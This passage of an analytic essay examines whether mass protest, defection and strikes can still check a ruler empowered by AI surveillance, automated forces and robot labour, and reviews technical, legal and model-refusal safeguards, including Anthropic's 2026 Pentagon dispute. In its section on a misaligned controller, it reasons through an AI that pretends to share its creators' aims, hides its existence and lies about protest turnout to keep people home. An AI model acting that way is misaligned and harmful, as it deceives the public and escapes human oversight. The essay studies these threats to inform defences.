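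1. Resistance constrains a ruler through numbers, refusal by soldiers and police, and withheld labour. Davidson and colleagues write that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues call revolution the population's last resort.
2. AI surveillance keeps the numbers down. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts real pressure on institutions. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help governments watch people and target opponents, but they rely on this much less.
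3. AI forces replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Both works argue this, and it is central to *AI-enabled coups*.
4. AI workers replace the people who might strike. Both works argue this too.

If all four premises are true, popular resistance fails as a check on the controller. Kulveit and colleagues write that such a state would have removed a check that "has shaped human societies for millennia".

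Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years.

Premise 2 has little direct support in either work. Kulveit and colleagues cite one earlier publication for it and offer no test of whether a state can do it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes a system already used for this purpose, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China's Xinjiang region. The system combines data from cameras, wifi and police checkpoints, and flags people or groups whose behaviour it rates as risky. The paper gives no figures for how often the system is right, and repression in Xinjiang is so heavy that the system would probably frighten people even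 if it picked names at random.

### How much depends on network analysis

Automated force and labour could defeat most resistance without any network analysis. Suppose a ruler has both, but AI never gets good at finding organisers. If a million people filled the capital, the machines guarding the palace would still obey their orders, and the ports and power stations would keep running. The crowd could block roads, damage equipment or shame the ruler's remaining human supporters, but it would have lost most of its power over him.

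Suppose the ruler has excellent surveillance but still needs human police and workers. Suppose also that one serious campaign against him begins every year, and that half of the campaigns he fails to stop early bring him down, which is close to the historical success rate of nonviolent campaigns.

| Share of campaigns stopped early | Chance that he survives 5 years | Chance that he survives 20 years |
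|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 88% | 60% |

These rates are invented, and the calculation treats each year as independent, although both sides would learn from earlier attempts. But it suggests that surveillance alone is better at delaying a ruler's overthrow than at preventing it. The ruler could use the delay to replace his police and workers with machines. Network analysis would then matter most during the transition, while he still depends on people.

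A leader may not need to automate all of his forces. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An automated force of that size may be enough to take a capital, but controlling hundreds of protests across a large country would require far more machines.

Replacing strikers would also be a huge task. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories mass-produce robots. At $1, replacing five million strikers for an eight-hour day would cost $40 million, which a government could easily afford. But somebody would have to build the robots before the strike, and the robots would have to be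 able to do the strikers' work.

Partial automation could help either side. If a port replaces 1,000 dockers with machines and 20 engineers, those 20 can close it on their own. But a government can watch, bribe or threaten 20 people much more easily than 1,000. Surveillance too inaccurate to control a whole workforce might be good enough to control the few people machines can't yet replace.

A ruler with income from AI would also need less from taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. However, oil states still employ human soldiers, so they show only what happens when a ruler stops depending on people's taxes.

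*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who can still strike might interrupt it. If dockers or data centre technicians resisted early enough, a ruler might never reach the point where he could do without them.

### A captured controller and its allies

A captured controller begins with human allies. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could make the weapons obey him personally, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, a hacker could take over weapons already in service, or a company or official could secretly manufacture an army. The first three work only if the armed forces have already deployed AI weapons widely. Until then, generals, engineers and officials can refuse, leak the plan or switch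 something off.

Once in power, the ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. Allies who foresee this have a strong reason to abandon him while he still needs them, but they face a collective action problem of their own. Ten generals might stop the coup if they objected together, but each will probably lose his job if he objects alone.

Surveillance could be more effective against these insiders than against the public, because plotters make up a larger share of them. Suppose 25 of a ruler's 500 senior officials are plotting against him. With the error rates from the Operation Infinito mafia study, software would flag about 17 of the plotters and 13 loyal officials. About 56% of the flags would be correct, compared with only 0.2% in the search of a whole country at the same error rates. No study has tested this on officials, who may be better than most people at hiding their contacts.

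A controller might also misread the public, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make this worse. If police train software to find dissidents from arrest records, it will flag the kinds of people they already suspected. Officers then arrest more of those people, and the new arrests seem to confirm that the software works. People in a democracy can expose the mistake in court or in the press, but in a dictatorship the officials who could correct it may share the software's bias or be afraid to speak.

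Officials can also keep bad news out of a system that would have reported it accurately. Farrell and colleagues describe how local authorities in Wuhan bypassed China's online system for reporting disease outbreaks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and punished a doctor who gave an early warning.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes mistakes more likely.

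An AI adviser might weaken both objections. It could be both loyal and competent, and it could read people's private messages instead of relying on arrest records or nervous officials. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2022, before governments could use today's language models for this. But people who know that software reads their messages may lie in them, and a ruler who dislikes bad news may have his engineers train the adviser to soften it.

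A misled ruler is also less likely to fall if he has automated his police. Nepal's government misjudged the public and fell within two days of the police killing protesters. If its police had been machines that obeyed every order, it might have survived the same mistake. The objection is therefore much stronger against premise 2 than against premises 3 and 4.

### A misaligned controller

No historical case shows how people would resist a misaligned controller, so what follows is reasoning rather than evidence. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such a controller could emerge from a human coup if the plotters unknowingly used AI that only pretended to share their aims.

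Such a controller may have no allies who know what they are serving. Its enforcers would have no relatives among the protesters, and it would have no ministers who could turn against it. But at first it might depend on people even more than a human ruler does. It would need electricity, chips and repairs, and until robots could supply them, it would rely on people who thought they were working for an ordinary company or government. If those people learned the truth, they could shut it down by walking out, so it would have a strong reason to hide.

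Hiding would also protect a controller from protest, because people can't demand that it step down if they don't know it exists. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write the laws and even interpret them. A movement might then force a minister to resign but leave the real decision-maker in place.

The AI might also run the channels people use to organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to choose, summarise and personalise more of people's news and culture, and to become their advisers and companions. Suppose 10,000 people would each march if they expected at least 2,000 others to join. Each asks an assistant how many are going, and it answers 200. Everyone stays at home, without any arrests that might anger people. In Xu's experiment, too, surveillance had its largest effect on what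 students expected others to do.

People could discover the lie by meeting in person, where members of a union branch, for example, can count raised hands themselves. A movement that organised only face to face would grow more slowly but be much harder to deceive.

A human ruler may also want a working economy, a good reputation abroad or the admiration of his subjects, all of which give people something to bargain with. A misaligned AI might want none of these. Kulveit and colleagues note that past harmful regimes still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A controller that could run everything with machines wouldn't depend on people in this way.

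The earlier evidence therefore applies differently to the two controllers.

| Evidence | Captured controller | Misaligned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns since 1900, including defections by police | Applies while people staff the police and the economy | Applies only to people who work for it, and only if they find out |
| Threshold models and surveillance experiments | Apply, because they describe the public | Apply if people know there is something to resist |
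| Accuracy tests on network data | Useful, though a state may have more data and newer software | Less useful if the AI carries everyone's messages |
| Secret police archives | Useful for the public's fear and anger, less so for mistakes made by human officers | Useful only for the public's fear and anger |
| Concessions after protest | Apply if the ruler still needs parliament, trade or allies | Unknown |

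Evidence about how the public behaves will remain applicable longest, because the public is the only part of the conflict that stays human in every case. Evidence about defection will stop applying first, once machines replace the forces that could refuse orders. A ruler could make that change gradually, and outsiders might not notice when machines replaced the last such unit.

### Citizens' AI, leaderless movements and concessions

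Citizens also have AI, and *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) describes how activists use it. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, media organisations used two AI-generated newscasters so that the government couldn't punish real ones. Other groups use AI to organise evidence of human rights abuses or check claims in propaganda.

Cevallos, who works for the activist-training organisation CANVAS, acknowledges that states will always have more money, data and computing power than activists, as well as police and courts. Activists often wait a year or more for the resources to counter a new technology. Cevallos still thinks skill can make up for some of this, because a movement can win by being quicker and more inventive. That is plausible for tasks such as translating leaflets or planning a march, which don't require data on the whole population. But an AI assistant can't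 take a protester's place in front of the police, and in Dragu and Lupu's model, technology that helps both sides eventually favours the ruler.

It also matters who controls the assistant. A government can order a company to hand over a user's conversations or cut off the service. Barez and colleagues point out that people can increasingly run capable models on their own devices, which makes both harder. People resisting a misaligned controller might need independent models, since an online assistant could be another copy of the system they were resisting.

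Davidson and colleagues see a bigger danger in a few people having access to much stronger AI than everyone else. They recommend sharing most strategic planning abilities widely, so that no group can easily outmanoeuvre the rest. They would restrict military abilities, though, so the shared AI would help citizens plan a strike but not stop an automated army.

Another objection is that leaderless movements offer few targets. Siegel's simulations support this, because targeted arrests worked no better than random ones in networks without leaders. But in most movements, a few people at some stage choose the date and persuade others to come, and early detection would be most dangerous to the movement then. A ruler can also deter a leaderless crowd by frightening everyone, and can use automated weapons to do this without identifying any organizers.

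Early detection could also lead to concessions instead of arrests. A government that sees anger rising over bread prices can lower the prices. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2013 study which speculated that China was slow to delete online complaints because its leaders learned from them what was going wrong. However, Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance spent more on security while their welfare spending grew more slowly. A president who has stayed in office illegally can't satisfy a movement that wants him gone, so early warning is mostly useful to him for repression. A misaligned controller might give people almost anything it could easily provide, as long as they didn't ask for control.

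### Protecting data before a crisis

Limits on data collection do the most good before anyone seizes power, because a captured government can repeal a privacy law in a day but can't search records that nobody kept. New surveillance could map many current contacts within a few months, but it couldn't recover a list of people who attended protests years ago. In the earlier example, such a list made the search for organisers far more precise, so deleting it would take away much of the ruler's head start.

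Barez and colleagues propose three kinds of technical protection. The first is privacy, including a method called differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics. In its standard form, it guarantees for every person and every possible result that

*chance of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it*.

If ε is 0.1, including someone's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals very little about that person. A city could use this method to publish travel statistics without exposing anyone's journeys. But the method gives no protection against police who hold the original records. A smaller ε also makes the statistics less accurate.

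Encryption is more directly useful to organisers, although it didn't protect Lena's messages once police had her phone. It also doesn't always hide who contacted whom, which is the information network analysis needs. Governments also want ways around it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 plan by a European Union expert group whose 42 recommendations included keeping telecommunications data and creating back doors to encryption. A captured government could use a back door that was built for lawful investigations.

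The second proposal is for AI systems to come with reliable explanations of their decisions. Someone flagged as a threat could then show a court that the software had relied on their religion or their friends. This could restrain a police force that answers to judges, but a ruler who controls the courts could ignore the explanation.

The third is to give people tools that confuse surveillance, such as software that disguises faces or patterns of internet traffic. One objection is that the state will always win such an arms race. Barez and colleagues reply that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression more expensive. If these tools cut recall from 90% to 60% in a search for 1,000 organisers, 300 more would escape notice. But the tools may stop working when the police update their software, and if only activists use them, using one suggests that a person is an activist. They would protect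 organisers best if phones included them by default.

Barez and colleagues concede that determined authorities could ban the tools, ignore the evidence from audits or force people to give up data. Their proposals would make capture harder and slower but do much less against a controller that had already succeeded.

### Rules for governments and models that refuse orders

Legal rules have weaknesses even in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Human oversight was often ineffective because the people using a system didn't follow the rules, and regulation had gaps that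 left it unable to deter misuse. Barez and colleagues add that the European Union's AI Act has a national security exemption that governments could use to justify watching protesters.

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, that several independent companies should supply it, and that people should be able to switch it off remotely. They more tentatively suggest banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with a human uprising.

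This ban would directly protect the power to refuse. A ruler could break it or call the protesters foreign agents, but sending armed robots against a crowd would be an obvious violation, which might help officers and legislators agree on when to turn against him. The ban would not protect the power to strike. A law requiring human staff in ports and power stations might, but competition would pressure companies and governments to abandon it.

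Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They acknowledge that this is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may contradict each other about what is legal, and a model may lack the information to determine which is right. A leader might also use a well-crafted legal argument to get the model's help, or obtain a version without safeguards.

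Machines would also differ from soldiers in how they refuse orders, because copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a ruler has ten military units, each with a 70% chance of obeying an order to attack a crowd. Human units decide separately, while AI units all run the same model and act together.

| Units he needs | Chance of success with human units | Chance of success with AI units |
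|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |

Real soldiers watch what other units do, so their decisions wouldn't be fully independent. But the example suggests that shared software is most useful to a ruler who needs nearly all his forces, as he might during a nationwide uprising. When he needs only a few obedient units, a model that reliably refuses would be a better safeguard than soldiers, because he couldn't look for a more willing battalion. If he bought models from several suppliers, the AI forces would behave more like the human ones.

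### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let a government use its AI for surveillance. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, though it sold the Pentagon Claude for other uses.

In January the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal. The government argued that the armed forces needed full access to technology in their sensitive systems, and that a company should not decide how they used it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth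 gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

Hegseth then had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Afterward, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic challenged the designation in a federal appeals court in Washington and filed a separate case in California.

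On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic, finding that Hegseth had acted within his authority. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

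The judge in California ruled differently on the measures in that case. Law&Crime quotes the order as calling the broad measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", but the order also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. So even if Anthropic won completely, the government could still buy a model from a company with fewer restrictions or run an openly available one itself. Refusal can block surveillance only if every capable supplier refuses and the government has no adequate model it can run itself.

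No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance, and the Pentagon denies that it planned any. But the refusal made the disagreement public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and several civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. By contrast, COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before burglars exposed it. A public refusal can warn legislators and citizens while they still have time to act, but the warning is useful only if they are free to respond.

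Refusal can also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. A smaller company might give in without telling anyone. The phrase "all lawful purposes" would also offer little protection under a captured government, which could make mass surveillance lawful.

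The government's objection to a company's veto also has some force. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and a company that can withdraw a model from an elected government has great power. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous uses, together with oversight by legislators and independent auditors. A veto could restrain a government trying to misuse AI, but it couldn't restrain a misaligned system that had stopped obeying its supplier. The company would have to withhold that system before anyone deployed it.
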